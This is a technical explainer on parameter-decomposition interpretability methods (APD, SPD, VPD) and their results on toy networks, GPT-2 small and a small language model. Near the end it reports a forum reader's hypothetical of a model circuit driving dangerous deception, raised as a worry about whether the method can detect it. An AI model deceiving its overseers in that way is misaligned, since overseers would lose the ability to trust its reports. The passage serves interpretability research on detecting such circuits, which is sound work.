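To test whether APD could find mechanisms that span layers, Braun and colleagues split the 50 neurons between two layers and started with 200 components. APD again found components that matched single functions, and these used neurons in both layers. However, more components computed two functions than in the one-layer network. Limiting each component to rank one per layer removed most of this mixing. The next method, SPD, takes this restriction further.

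An appendix describes a network that the researchers wrote by hand instead of training, so they already knew its mechanisms. The network computes four curves, and four switches in the input determine which of them it adds together. It uses a separate group of ten neurons for each curve.

APD did worst on this network. Small changes in the settings gave very different results, and the paper describes the run it shows as cherry-picked. Even in that run, some components contained weights where the network had none, and some of the weights for two curves ended up in the wrong components. The output was still almost perfect, so matching the network's output did not guarantee finding the right components. Braun and colleagues suggest that APD may have struggled because the network was handmade. Sharkey told Filan that gradient attributions "didn't play nice" with it.

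### Why APD stayed on toy models

Braun and colleagues say that APD is suitable only for toy models, because it takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to its settings. They estimate that in the worst case, the compute needed for full-size components would grow with the square of the network's size, though they expect more efficient versions to avoid this.

The settings changed from one experiment to the next:

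| Network | Mechanisms an average input uses | k | β (minimality) | α (simplicity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, width 2 | 0.25 | 0.211 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 40 features, width 10 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 functions, one layer | 1 | 1.28 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 functions, two layers | 1 | 1.28 | 2 | 7 |
| Handmade, four curves | 0.2 | 0.2217 | 5 | 5 |

The faithfulness loss had a weight of 1 in every case but the last, where it was 0.1. Braun and colleagues did not test all these differences and think that more uniform settings would have worked about as well. But they report that the results depended strongly on the loss weights and, to a lesser extent, on k. In their summary of the paper, they say APD was "largely able" to decompose the toy networks but needed a lot of tuning.

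Choosing k is the most awkward part of applying this method to real networks. Sharkey told Filan that the team searched for values of k that gave the known mechanisms. That search isn't possible for a language model, because we don't have a list of its mechanisms to compare the results with.

The attributions are another weakness, because a gradient only measures the effect of a tiny change. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two words with scores of 10 and 0, so the first word gets 99.995 percent. Based on the gradient, removing a component that supplies the whole score of 10 should lower this share by about 0.05 percentage points, but it would actually fall to 50 percent. APD could therefore drop a component that the network depends on.

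Braun and colleagues hoped that APD would be somewhat less sensitive to its settings in larger networks, since the model with 40 features had been easier than the one with 5. But when Bushnaq and colleagues introduced SPD, they reported that this sensitivity made APD struggle even with toy networks if they had more than two layers.

### The trouble with compressed computation

The 50-neuron network was meant to show that APD could decompose *computation in superposition*, where a network computes more functions than it has neurons by sharing neurons among functions that are rarely needed together. Braun and colleagues suspected that their network might be doing something slightly different, so they gave it a separate name.

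*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) showed that the suspicion was justified. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote both this paper and the APD paper. The new paper traced the network's good performance to the random matrix that spreads 100 inputs over 1,000 numbers. The directions the matrix assigns to the inputs are only approximately perpendicular, so a little of each input leaks into the outputs for the others. The neurons therefore both compute the ReLUs and correct the leak.

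The simple solution, with one neuron for each of 50 functions, has an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, on each active feature. (The average of ReLU(x)² is 1/6, and this solution misses half of the functions.) The trained network has an error of about 0.06. This advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed the leak. When they put the leak back and gradually increased it, the error at first fell almost linearly.

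They also tested whether the original network needed the leak only to learn a good solution and could then perform well without it. When they moved a network trained with the leak to the same task without one, its error immediately rose to the level of the simple solution or above. They could not work out everything the network does, but the directions its neurons use lie mostly in a 50-dimensional space determined by the leak.

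This weakens the claim that APD separated 100 computations in superposition. The expected answer came from the task, and the network turned out to be doing something else as well, yet APD returned a component for each function. One reason may be that the inputs are so sparse. If only one input is active, the weights that read the inputs can always be divided into one rank-one part per input, even in a network with random weights. Finding 100 parts in these weights is therefore weak evidence of how the network computes.

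Half of the weights that APD decomposed write the neurons' results back, and this half is more informative because the answer was less obvious. APD divided these weights into about 100 parts, one for each function. SPD later treated them as a single mechanism of rank 50 that the network uses on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and attribute APD's answer to a poor choice of k, though they admit they were originally unsure which answer to expect.

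*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) improved the test by removing the leak and training the network to minimize the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. A network that makes no error on 50 functions and an error of 1 on the other 50 has a lower average squared error than one that makes an error of 0.75 on all 100 (0.50 against 0.56), but a higher average fourth power (0.50 against 0.32). The new training therefore rewards sharing the neurons among all the functions. According to the accompanying post, the idea came from a comment by Lucius Bushnaq, another of APD's authors.

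The resulting network gives each function its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 combinations. To check this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one input produced and moved them to the neurons belonging to another input. In every pair they tried, the network's strongest output was then the one for the second input. They also rebuilt the network from just the list of combinations and three numbers. The rebuilt network's loss was 13 percent higher than the trained network's, while the simple solution's loss was about 28 times the trained network's.

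They have not explained every detail of the weights, but this is much closer to a known answer than was available for the original network. They plan to use it to test APD and SPD.

### What a test with a known answer can show

The toy experiments showed that gradient descent can recover mechanisms spread over many neurons, and over two layers, from a network's weights, which was not obvious beforehand. But the researchers tuned APD until it gave the answers they expected, so the experiments show that good settings exist, not that someone who didn't know the answers could have found them. It would be fairer to choose the settings on one set of networks and then test them on others.

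Filan also worried that the tests were mostly about how networks represent things. In both main toy models, each expected part corresponds to one input, whereas real mechanisms might involve several steps or act on any input. Sharkey agreed and suggested inserting an identity or rotation matrix in the middle of the toy model of superposition. Every input uses all of this matrix, so APD should leave it in one piece while still dividing the matrices around it. Sharkey expected APD to manage this but could not remember whether the team had got it to work. APD failed when Bushnaq and colleagues tried it with an identity matrix.

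A network also may not have a single correct decomposition, and Sharkey told Filan that he was undecided about this. Even a network's designer may just have one description that is shorter than the others, in which case a "known" mechanism is the best description found so far. For some networks, the best description may be the whole network. Sharkey thinks this could happen with small networks trained on modular addition, where every mechanism may be active all the time, and he accepts that APD would then return the network undivided.

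Passing these tests should therefore raise confidence in APD only a little, since a method that could never handle a language model might also pass them. The failures are more informative. APD had trouble with a third layer and with one extra matrix, in models small enough that memory was not the obstacle. Its developers blamed the attributions and the need to choose k. SPD replaced both but kept the idea of splitting weights into a sum of sparsely used parts. In the 2026 VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues credit APD and SPD with most of the core ideas behind their method.

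## Toy models and first transformers: stochastic parameter decomposition

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) removes random amounts of a network's parts during training and checks whether the output stays the same. The earlier method, APD, only used gradients to estimate the effect of removing a part. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced SPD in June 2025 and tested it on toy networks, including some that APD could not decompose. By November, two independent researchers had tried it on transformers.

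### How SPD works

SPD splits each weight matrix W into C rank-one subcomponents u_c v_cᵀ, where C can be larger than the rank of the matrix. In the toy network with 50 neurons and a width of 1,000, each subcomponent has 1,050 numbers, compared with about 100,000 for a full-size component. A faithfulness loss like APD's makes the subcomponents add up to the original matrix. SPD has no simplicity loss, because every subcomponent has rank one and belongs to a single matrix.

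The main new element is *causal importance*, g_c(x), a number from 0 to 1 that measures how necessary subcomponent c is for input x. A value of 1 means the whole subcomponent has to stay, 0.95 means up to 5 percent of it can be removed, and 0 means removing any fraction of it should make no difference. Measuring this directly would take far too many ablations, so SPD trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict it. In most of the toy experiments, this network had 16 hidden neurons. Its only input was the dot product of v_c with the activations entering the matrix.

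SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number called a *mask*:

```
m_c  =  g_c + (1 − g_c) × r_c        r_c random, between 0 and 1
```

The mask always lies between the subcomponent's importance, g_c, and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 is kept whole, one with 0.5 keeps at least half its strength, and one with 0 can keep any amount from none to all.

Three losses use these numbers, in addition to the faithfulness loss:

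```
L_all         =  distance between f(x) with the original weights
                 and f(x) with every matrix masked

L_layerwise   =  the same distance with only one matrix masked,
                 averaged over the matrices

L_importance  =  sum over all subcomponents of |g_c(x)|^p

L_SPD  =  L_faithfulness + β₁ L_all + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ L_importance
```

Masking every matrix at once gives a noisy training signal, so Bushnaq and colleagues added the layerwise loss, which still compares outputs at the end of the network. With only these two losses, SPD could set every importance to 1 and never remove anything. The importance loss pushes the importances down until the removals start to damage the output.

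In the toy experiments, p was 1 or 2. A sparse autoencoder could lower a p = 2 penalty from 1 to 0.5 by splitting an activation of 1 into two activations of 0.5. In SPD, splitting a necessary subcomponent in two raises the penalty from 1 to 2, because both halves are necessary for the output and so each has an importance of 1.

### One masked forward pass

The matrix W from the first section gives (4, 4) on input a = (1, 1) and (2, −2) on input b = (1, −1). Suppose that SPD has, partway through training, split it into three subcomponents:

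```
     W      =      T1     +      T2      +      T3

  [ 3  1 ]      [ 2  2 ]      [  1   1 ]      [ 0  -2 ]
  [ 1  3 ]  =   [ 2  2 ]  +   [ -1  -1 ]  +   [ 0   2 ]
```

On b, T3 produces the whole output and the other two contribute nothing. On a, T1 produces the whole output, while T2 and T3 contribute (2, −2) and (−2, 2), which cancel. Suppose that the importance networks have therefore given T1 a value of 1 on input a, and T2 and T3 a value of 0. One masked forward pass could go like this:

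| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution on a | (4, 4) | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) |
| Importance g | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random number r | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Mask m | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Masked contribution | (4, 4) | (0.6, −0.6) | (−1.6, 1.6) |

The masked contributions add up to (3, 5) instead of (4, 4), a mean squared error of 1. The error averages two thirds over many random draws. If APD had kept only T1 for this input, it would have removed T2 and T3 together, obtained exactly (4, 4) and measured no error.

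Gradient descent can reduce the error by raising the importances. If T2 and T3 each have an importance of 0.5, the same random numbers give masks of 0.65 and 0.9, an output of (3.5, 4.5) and an error of 0.25. But with p = 1, the importance loss on this input doubles from 1 to 2. Changing the subcomponents instead gives a lower total loss. If T2 shrinks to zero and T3 turns into P2, the second part of the hand-made split in the first section, neither contributes anything on a. Every possible mask then gives (4, 4), and the importance loss stays at 1.

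### Why random removal replaced attributions and top-k

SPD removes components, whereas APD only estimated the effect of removing them. In the earlier attention-head example, a masked forward pass can therefore reveal the large drop in attention that the gradient missed. Bushnaq and colleagues add that attribution errors did lasting harm, because APD then trained the wrong components to perform the computation.

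Random masks also make it possible for training to restore a component that was wrongly dropped. A component that APD dropped for some input received no gradient from that input, so nothing pushed it back into use. In SPD, even a subcomponent with an importance of 0 is partly present in almost every pass, so it keeps receiving gradients.

APD's simplicity loss penalized the size of its components' weights, so those weights came out too small. SPD penalizes only the components' importances. This lowers the importances slightly, for example from 1 to 0.95, but doesn't shrink the weights.

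Finally, SPD users no longer have to say in advance how many parts an average input needs. They still have to choose β₃, the weight of the importance loss, which Bushnaq and colleagues describe as much more forgiving than APD's k. If there were no noise and inactive mechanisms had no effect, any β₃ above zero should make the right decomposition the best one. In the experiments, β₃ ranged from 0.003 for the smallest network to 0.000005 for the three-layer one, a factor of 600. The different tasks may explain some of that range, but the range still shows that β₃ does not carry over from one network to the next.

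Bushnaq and colleagues suggest ways to set β₃ when nobody knows the right answer. One is to insert a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, into a language model and see whether SPD recovers it. Another is to check that some importances reach 1 on most inputs, since β₃ is probably too high if none do.

### SPD and APD on the same toy networks

The table compares the two methods. For the last three networks, Bushnaq and colleagues settled on the expected answers after seeing SPD's results.

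| Network | Expected parts | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, width 2 | 5 columns | Found, at 89% of their true length | Found, at 99% |
| 40 features, width 10 | 40 columns | Found, at 94% | Found, at 101% |
| Same two, with an identity matrix in the middle | 5 columns + 2 pieces of the identity; 40 + 10 | Failed | Found |
| 100 functions, one layer | 100 parts that read the inputs; one of rank 50 that writes the results | Split both halves by function; some parts did a second function | Found |
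| 100 functions, two layers | The same, spread over both layers | More parts that did two functions | Found, but slightly too strong |
| 102 functions, three layers | 102 reading parts; one writing part of rank 51 | Struggled | Found, but dependent on the random starting point |

On the two superposition models, the directions SPD recovered matched the true columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000, slightly better than APD's. SPD also left spare capacity unused. In the smallest model, 15 of the 20 subcomponents it began with shrank to almost nothing.

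Sharkey had proposed the identity matrix to Filan as a test. SPD uses only rank-one pieces, so it could not keep the matrix whole, but it split it into the fewest pieces that the matrix's rank allows. Someone then has to regroup the pieces after noticing that they always act together. Bushnaq and colleagues could do this by eye because they knew what to look for, and they left an automatic grouping method to later work.

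The three-layer network had 17 neurons in each layer. SPD's success there suggests that APD failed because of its procedure and not because of the idea of splitting weights, so this repair counts in favor of parameter decomposition. But SPD finds only pieces of the whole mechanisms that APD looked for.

The comparison is less one-sided than the table suggests. For the one-layer network, SPD started with exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix, the number expected in the reading half, so it could not have found more. The two- and three-layer networks were better tests, because SPD started with 400 and 500. The mechanisms of the networks that compute many functions later turned out to be less certain than the researchers had assumed. The SPD paper gives no result for the handmade network with four curves, on which APD had done worst. Goodfire acknowledges that SPD still has "non-trivial sensitivity"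 to its settings.

### The apparent feature splitting

The identity matrix also tests whether parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting. If the five features in the smallest model point along unit vectors d₁ to d₅, spread evenly around a circle, then the five rank-one matrices d₁d₁ᵀ, d₂d₂ᵀ and so on add up to 2.5 times the identity. Adding two more subcomponents that sum to −1.5 times the identity makes the total equal the identity. For an input along d₁, keeping d₁d₁ᵀ and dropping the other six parts at once would give the right output with one active part instead of two. This would be feature splitting, and checking the sum of the parts would not detect it. Random masks do detect it, because they leave the other six parts partly switched on, so those parts no longer cancel.

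SPD did not split the identity matrix in this way, but one figure in the paper shows something similar for the one-layer network with 100 functions. When Bushnaq and colleagues set β₃ too high, the part that writes the results split into about 100 subcomponents, roughly one for each function. Many of them also had small importances for other functions, and the largest importances fell well below 1.

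The cause was the function applied to the importance networks' raw output. This output can be any number, and an ordinary *hard sigmoid* would clip it to the range from 0 to 1. A clipped value has no gradient, so a subcomponent whose raw output fell to −3 would be stuck at 0. SPD therefore used a leaky version for the masks, which turned −3 into −0.03. Bushnaq and colleagues had reasoned that multiplying a subcomponent by a slightly negative number does no harm if the subcomponent has no effect on the output.

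In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that negative masks made training unstable. Their new version of the function returns exactly 0 for negative inputs but still passes on a hundredth of the gradient when that would raise the importance. With this change, the splitting "largely disappeared".

The explanation is convincing because the repair worked, though the paper describes the result in one sentence and does not show the new decomposition. The splitting came from a stronger penalty rather than from more subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues say that extra subcomponents went unused in every model they decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy models and a small language model trained on simple stories. They publish the counts for only one language model, decomposed with VPD.

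### The first transformers

Before SPD appeared, Chrisman and colleagues had tried a related method on part of a transformer. Their local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) pairs each input with another chosen at random and computes the gradient of the distance between their outputs. It then learns low-rank directions in weight space, a few of which should be enough to rebuild any one of these gradients. On toy networks, L3D found directions for single inputs and for groups of five inputs that always occurred together, with reconstruction errors of 6 to 32 percent where the paper reports them. On one attention block of the 8-million-parameter story model, 100 directions left an error of 40 percent, though many were easy to interpret. One mostly affected the prediction of "you" after "Thank". Chrisman and colleagues had done little tuning and suggest that more directions might reduce the error.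 They also acknowledge a more basic limitation, that L3D relies on gradients, as APD does. L3D also does not require its directions to add up to the network, so it cannot show that they include every mechanism.

Christensen and Smith adapted SPD to transformers. SPD's importance networks process each position in a text separately, so they give the same value to two occurrences of a word if both have the same activations. This is a problem in their example, "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", where the second "bank" matters more for predicting what follows "manager". Christensen and Smith therefore placed a small attention layer in front of the importance networks, so that the value at one position can depend on the rest of the text. On sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), this slowed training from 9 or 10 steps per second to 6.

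The first test used a toy transformer that had to learn *induction*, or continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. Each sequence had 64 tokens. A special token s appeared once at a random place and again at the end, and the model had to predict the token m that had followed the first s. The model had two attention layers with one head each, so it needed two steps. In the first layer, attention has to add to m's position the information that the previous token was s. In the second layer, attention from the final s has to locate that position and copy m.

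An attention head's *query* and *key* matrices determine which positions it reads from, and its *value* matrix determines what it copies. SPD could use up to 100 subcomponents for each matrix, but the query and key matrices needed only one each. In the first layer, the query subcomponent was active at m, and the key subcomponent was almost always active at the first s and sometimes elsewhere. In the second layer, the query subcomponent was active at the final s and the key subcomponent at m. The first layer's value matrix also needed one subcomponent, but the second layer's needed 11, with about five active at a time, probably because m could be any of 128 tokens and one direction cannot distinguish them all.

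This matches the expected circuit, and a separate check supports it. When Christensen and Smith removed the positional information from the query at m, its attention to the first s fell from 1.0 to 0.09. The kept subcomponents reproduced the second layer's attention almost perfectly, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) of 0.002, but the first layer's less well, at 0.385. The first layer may have matched less well because the training objective depended only on the final prediction, so attention could change at positions that did not affect it.

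### GPT-2 small on two sentences

Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences that the model completes correctly, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". For this run they used a simpler importance function without the attention layer. They found 96 active subcomponents, which they describe as a 99 percent reduction from the whole model. The count leaves out some of the computation, because an attention head whose query and key subcomponents are all inactive still averages over the words it can attend to.

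Three subcomponents in the first MLP layer stood out. Two were active only on "obe" (the end of "Kobe") and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Smith edited the original model. For a subcomponent that reads along v and writes along u, both scaled to length 1, they changed the weight matrix as follows:

```
W  ←  W − (uᵀWv) uvᵀ
```

After this edit, a signal along v no longer produces any output along u. Suppressing the directions for one athlete made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other sentence. For basketball, the edit worked best when it covered both the first and last name. Christensen and Smith also found that the edits left 100 other factual sentences largely unaffected.

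These edits are precise, and the decomposition found them without anyone specifying a layer. They are weaker evidence that the first MLP layer stores the facts. Christensen and Smith point out that people can edit a fact in a layer that does not store it. They showed that the model could still name Bryant's sport after they switched off the entire MLP layer where such an edit worked best. Their own edits might have removed information about who the sentence is about, rather than the link from athlete to sport. The edited model still named Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, but that question does not contain the name "Woods", so it would hardly have used the suppressed direction. Asking the edited model about something else, such as where Woods was born, would better distinguish the two explanations.

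Decomposing a model on two sentences is also much easier than decomposing it across its full range of inputs. The two sentences have about 15 tokens, so each matrix receives only about 15 different activation vectors. Fifteen rank-one pieces are always enough to reproduce what a matrix does to 15 inputs, even if its weights are random. A small number of active subcomponents is therefore partly a result of having so few inputs. The subcomponents still have to add up to the full weights, but the two sentences provide no test of whether the inactive ones correspond to mechanisms.

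With so few examples, SPD can also produce mechanisms that the original model doesn't have. Christensen and Smith often saw the last layer keep more active subcomponents than it should, which allowed the other layers to become very sparse. In the extreme case, a few new subcomponents in the last layer could write "golf" directly, and others could cancel them so that the total still matched the original weights. This shortcut would ruin many other predictions on a large dataset, but it does little harm on a dataset of two sentences.

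They countered this with losses that mask a random subset of layers and leave the others as they were in the original model. A shortcut in the last layer fails whenever that layer is not masked, and may be incompatible with the original layers when it is. This makes such shortcuts less likely to work but does not rule them out. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues note that nobody had tested an SPD decomposition against ablations chosen to do the most damage. Their own attempts to use SPD on language models had also run into problems that had not appeared in the toy networks, because random masks rarely include the most damaging combinations.

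## Decomposing a whole small language model

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) keeps SPD's random ablations and adds a search for the most damaging ones. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it in May 2026 and used it to split all the attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

### Why the parts must be removable in any combination

A useless decomposition can look perfect if we only ever remove all the unimportant parts together. The unrelated expert networks in the APD paper were one example. Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme one, with a made-up component for every text in the training data. This is a lookup table that someone could build without looking inside the network, and it would not work on a new text.

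We can see the problem in a network with a single weight. Suppose it multiplies its input by 3, and the data contain only the inputs 1, 2 and 5. We can give each input its own component of 3 and add a fourth component of −6, so that the components sum to 3. On the input 2, keeping only that input's component gives the correct output, 6. If we also keep half of the component for the input 5, the weight becomes 4.5 and the output becomes 9. The decomposition therefore fails if we remove the unimportant parts in some other combination.

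This requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one text and a second set explains it on another, the two sets together should give the right output on both. In the example, combining the components for inputs 1 and 2 gives a weight of 6, which is wrong for both. Without this property, researchers could explain thousands of separate predictions and still be unable to explain the whole network.

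### Searching for the worst ablation

SPD's random masks would expose this lookup table, but they can miss subtler faults because random errors tend to cancel. Suppose 10,000 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each shift some output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.3, but removing only the subcomponents that push it down shifts it by 50. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without searching for bad masks, a later search found masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

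VPD uses the same formula for its masks as SPD, m = g + (1 − g) × r, where g is a subcomponent's causal importance. Some of the r values are still random. VPD finds the others by *gradient ascent*, adjusting them in steps that increase the error while keeping them between 0 and 1. Starting a new search at every training step would be slow, so VPD carries one set of r values over from batch to batch and updates it three times per step. Evaluation starts a new search each time, to check that the decomposition isn't resistant only to the masks used in training.

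A search that could choose separate masks for each text would be too strict. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms still add a little noise to the output. This noise normally cancels, and the 10,000 small shifts in the example might be noise of this kind. But the search would find masks that make the noise add up, so no decomposition of such a network would pass. In evaluation, VPD therefore uses the same r values for every text in a batch. The noise differs from text to text, so no single set of r values can make all of it add up, but a systematic fault will still show up on many texts.

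Bushnaq and colleagues justify this by how people would use a decomposition. Someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the relevant subcomponents once, then run the edited model on many texts. That fixed edit is unlikely to match the noise on any one text, but it could easily trigger a systematic fault.

### The other changes to SPD

SPD's subcomponents add up only approximately to the original matrix. VPD treats what is left over as an extra part, the *delta component*:

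```
Δ  =  W − ( u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … )
```

The delta component always has an importance of 0, so training removes random and worst-case amounts of it as well. Unlike the subcomponents, it can have any rank, so it could hide a lot of computation. A separate loss keeps it small.

VPD also penalizes subcomponents that the model uses often, because a rank-one subcomponent can still combine more than one mechanism. If two mechanisms write along the same direction u but read along v₁ and v₂, their sum is u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which still has rank one. The importance loss does not favor separating them. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw subcomponents that seemed to do two unrelated things, depending on the sign of the dot product with v.

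For each subcomponent, let s be the sum of g^p over all the positions in a batch. The importance loss adds up s, and the new *frequency loss* adds up s × log₂(1 + s). A subcomponent needed at 1,000 positions adds 1,000 to the importance loss and about 9,970 to the frequency loss. Two subcomponents, each needed at 500 positions, together add 1,000 to the importance loss but only about 8,970 to the frequency loss. Splitting a subcomponent with two functions therefore lowers the total loss.

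The full loss has five terms:

```
L_VPD  =   0.5         × L_adversarial   error under the worst masks found
         + 0.5         × L_stochastic    error under random masks
         + 0.0002      × L_importance    sum of s
         + 0.0001      × L_frequency     sum of s × log₂(1 + s)
         + 10,000,000  × L_delta         mean squared entry of the delta components
```

The errors are KL divergences between the outputs of the original and masked models. The last coefficient is so large because the squared differences between weights are tiny, averaging about 0.0000024 at the end of training. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 over the run. High values make early training easier, and low ones bring the importance loss closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

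SPD used a separate small network to predict each importance, while VPD predicts all of them with one transformer. The transformer receives the activations entering every matrix and can use the whole text. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it was used to study.

VPD includes an explicit method for grouping subcomponents into full parameter components. It starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs of groups, favoring mergers that shorten the total description. It measures length almost as in the description-length argument for APD, with α bits for each subcomponent in a group. Because the method only considers which subcomponents the model needs at the same position in a text, it can miss mechanisms whose parts work at different positions, such as the query and key in an induction circuit. Bushnaq and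 colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually.

### What the decomposition recovered

The test model has a width of 768. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text, code and other material. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million weights.

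VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were "alive" at the end, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. A singular value decomposition of the same matrices would give 18,432 pieces. On average, 205 subcomponents had an importance above zero at each position in a text, or eight to nine per matrix. The last layer accounted for 92 of these and the second layer for 19.

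The quality of the decomposed model depends on which parts it includes. The table gives its *cross-entropy*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. *Pretraining compute recovered* is the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same cross-entropy. Only the first row includes the delta components.

| Parts kept | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
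|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

At a cross-entropy of 2.71, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of 6.7 percent. At 3.02, the probability is 4.9 percent. That drop is moderate, but it looks much larger when measured as a share of training compute, because language models improve slowly late in training. Even the 0.01 difference in the second row corresponds to 18 percent of the compute.

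Bushnaq and colleagues found only one published figure to compare this with. A sparse autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 10 percent when it replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4. VPD recovered 8 to 27 percent with all 24 matrices masked, but its model was far smaller, and the two models may have been at different points on their training curves.

The decomposition did worse when they searched for harmful masks:

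| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a KL divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the search had therefore found masks that made the model worse than guessing uniformly, even though the masks only affected parts that VPD had labeled as partly or wholly unimportant.

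It is hard to say whether VPD passes this test, because nobody knows how many steps a good decomposition should withstand. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that it should be robust to the ablations people would actually make. That standard is reasonable for editing a model, but less satisfactory for claiming that the parts are the network's mechanisms, because the researchers also say it is unclear whether this decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single predictions to combine into an explanation of the whole network.

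### The comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the cross-entropy rose. They tested ordinary transcoders and *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features can write to several later layers. For a given number of active parts, cross-entropy rose less with VPD than with either kind of transcoder, under three ways of counting the parts.

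The comparison gave VPD an advantage, however, because VPD trains on the model's final output while transcoders usually learn to reproduce activations one layer at a time. VPD's lead disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the final output. The results then depended on whether each transcoder received activations from the original model or activations that already contained errors from the transcoders in earlier layers.

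| Training | Rise in cross-entropy when tested the same way | When tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with earlier errors included |
| Transcoders, earlier errors included | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with original activations |
| Transcoders, one layer replaced at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

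Transcoders trained with earlier errors in their input had learned to compensate for them, so they did badly once the errors were gone. VPD's result barely changed between tests. This supports the argument that VPD's parts are closer to the computation in the original layers. However, someone who only needs an accurate replacement for a layer would do better with a suitably trained transcoder.

The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the features of ordinary transcoders. To test this, the researchers showed another language model several examples that activated a subcomponent and one that did not, and asked it to pick out the odd one. VPD scored this well only after they ignored importances below 0.1, which hardly affected the decomposed model's accuracy.

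They also tested for feature splitting by giving VPD between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the transcoders, the corresponding number grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is the clearest evidence so far for Sharkey's prediction that parameter decomposition can avoid feature splitting, at least in a model of this size.

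A second test of splitting is less convincing. It counted two components as a match if the cosine similarity between the directions they write to was above 0.5. By this measure, 57 percent of the features in a small transcoder had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 2.7 percent of the subcomponents in VPD. But separate runs of VPD agree poorly even when they have the same number of subcomponents. On average, the similarity between a subcomponent's writing direction and the closest one in another run is only 0.48. Many subcomponents may therefore have no match at all, which would make multiple matches rare.

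This disagreement also affects how to interpret VPD's results. The average similarity between runs falls to 0.28 when we compare whole rank-one matrices, against 0.01 for random starting points. Ordinary transcoders trained layer by layer reached 0.81 for their features, while those trained on the final output reached 0.44. According to Goodfire's summary of the paper, parts with the properties VPD aims for should reflect real computational structure. The paper allows that many decompositions may be equally good, in which case a subcomponent from one run is only one of several possible descriptions.

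### Attention shared between heads, and circuits that are always active

Many language models have an attention head that mostly attends to the previous token. In this model it is one of the six heads in the second layer, and it gives about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token. VPD traced this behavior to one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix. The model needs the query subcomponent on 97 percent of tokens and the key subcomponent on nearly 100 percent.

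Both subcomponents have substantial weights in several heads. The model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, so how strongly the two subcomponents interact depends on the distance between tokens. This pair interacts most strongly at short distances. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent in the layer made no noticeable difference. Someone studying heads one at a time could easily have attributed the behavior to a single head.

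These two subcomponents came up in the comments on the forum post announcing VPD. One reader worried that the method depends on each part affecting only a small share of tokens, while the most important circuits may be useful on many. For example, a circuit for playing a deceptive character who tries not to get caught might be rarely active during the first stage of training but much more active later if it were driving dangerous deception. The reader saw no clear solution but thought small transformers might still have sparse explanations.

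Lucius Bushnaq replied that VPD can find parts that the model uses almost everywhere, and gave the previous-token pair as an example. He agreed that it would struggle to separate several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position. If the circuits are inactive at different times, separating them should lower the training loss, but he did not know how well this would work in practice for circuits that the model uses often.

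The two-by-two matrix W from the first section shows why constant use is a problem. If every input needs all of W, then splitting it into P1 and P2 is no better than splitting it by columns, because both give two rank-one parts that are always active.

The advantage of separating two mechanisms shrinks gradually as they become more common. Suppose the model uses each on 1 percent of tokens, independently of the other. If the decomposition separates them, the model needs an average of 0.02 parts per token. If each part mixes the two, the model needs both parts whenever it uses either mechanism, so the average is about 0.04. If the model uses each mechanism on 90 percent of tokens, the averages are 1.8 and 1.98, so separating them saves only 9 percent.

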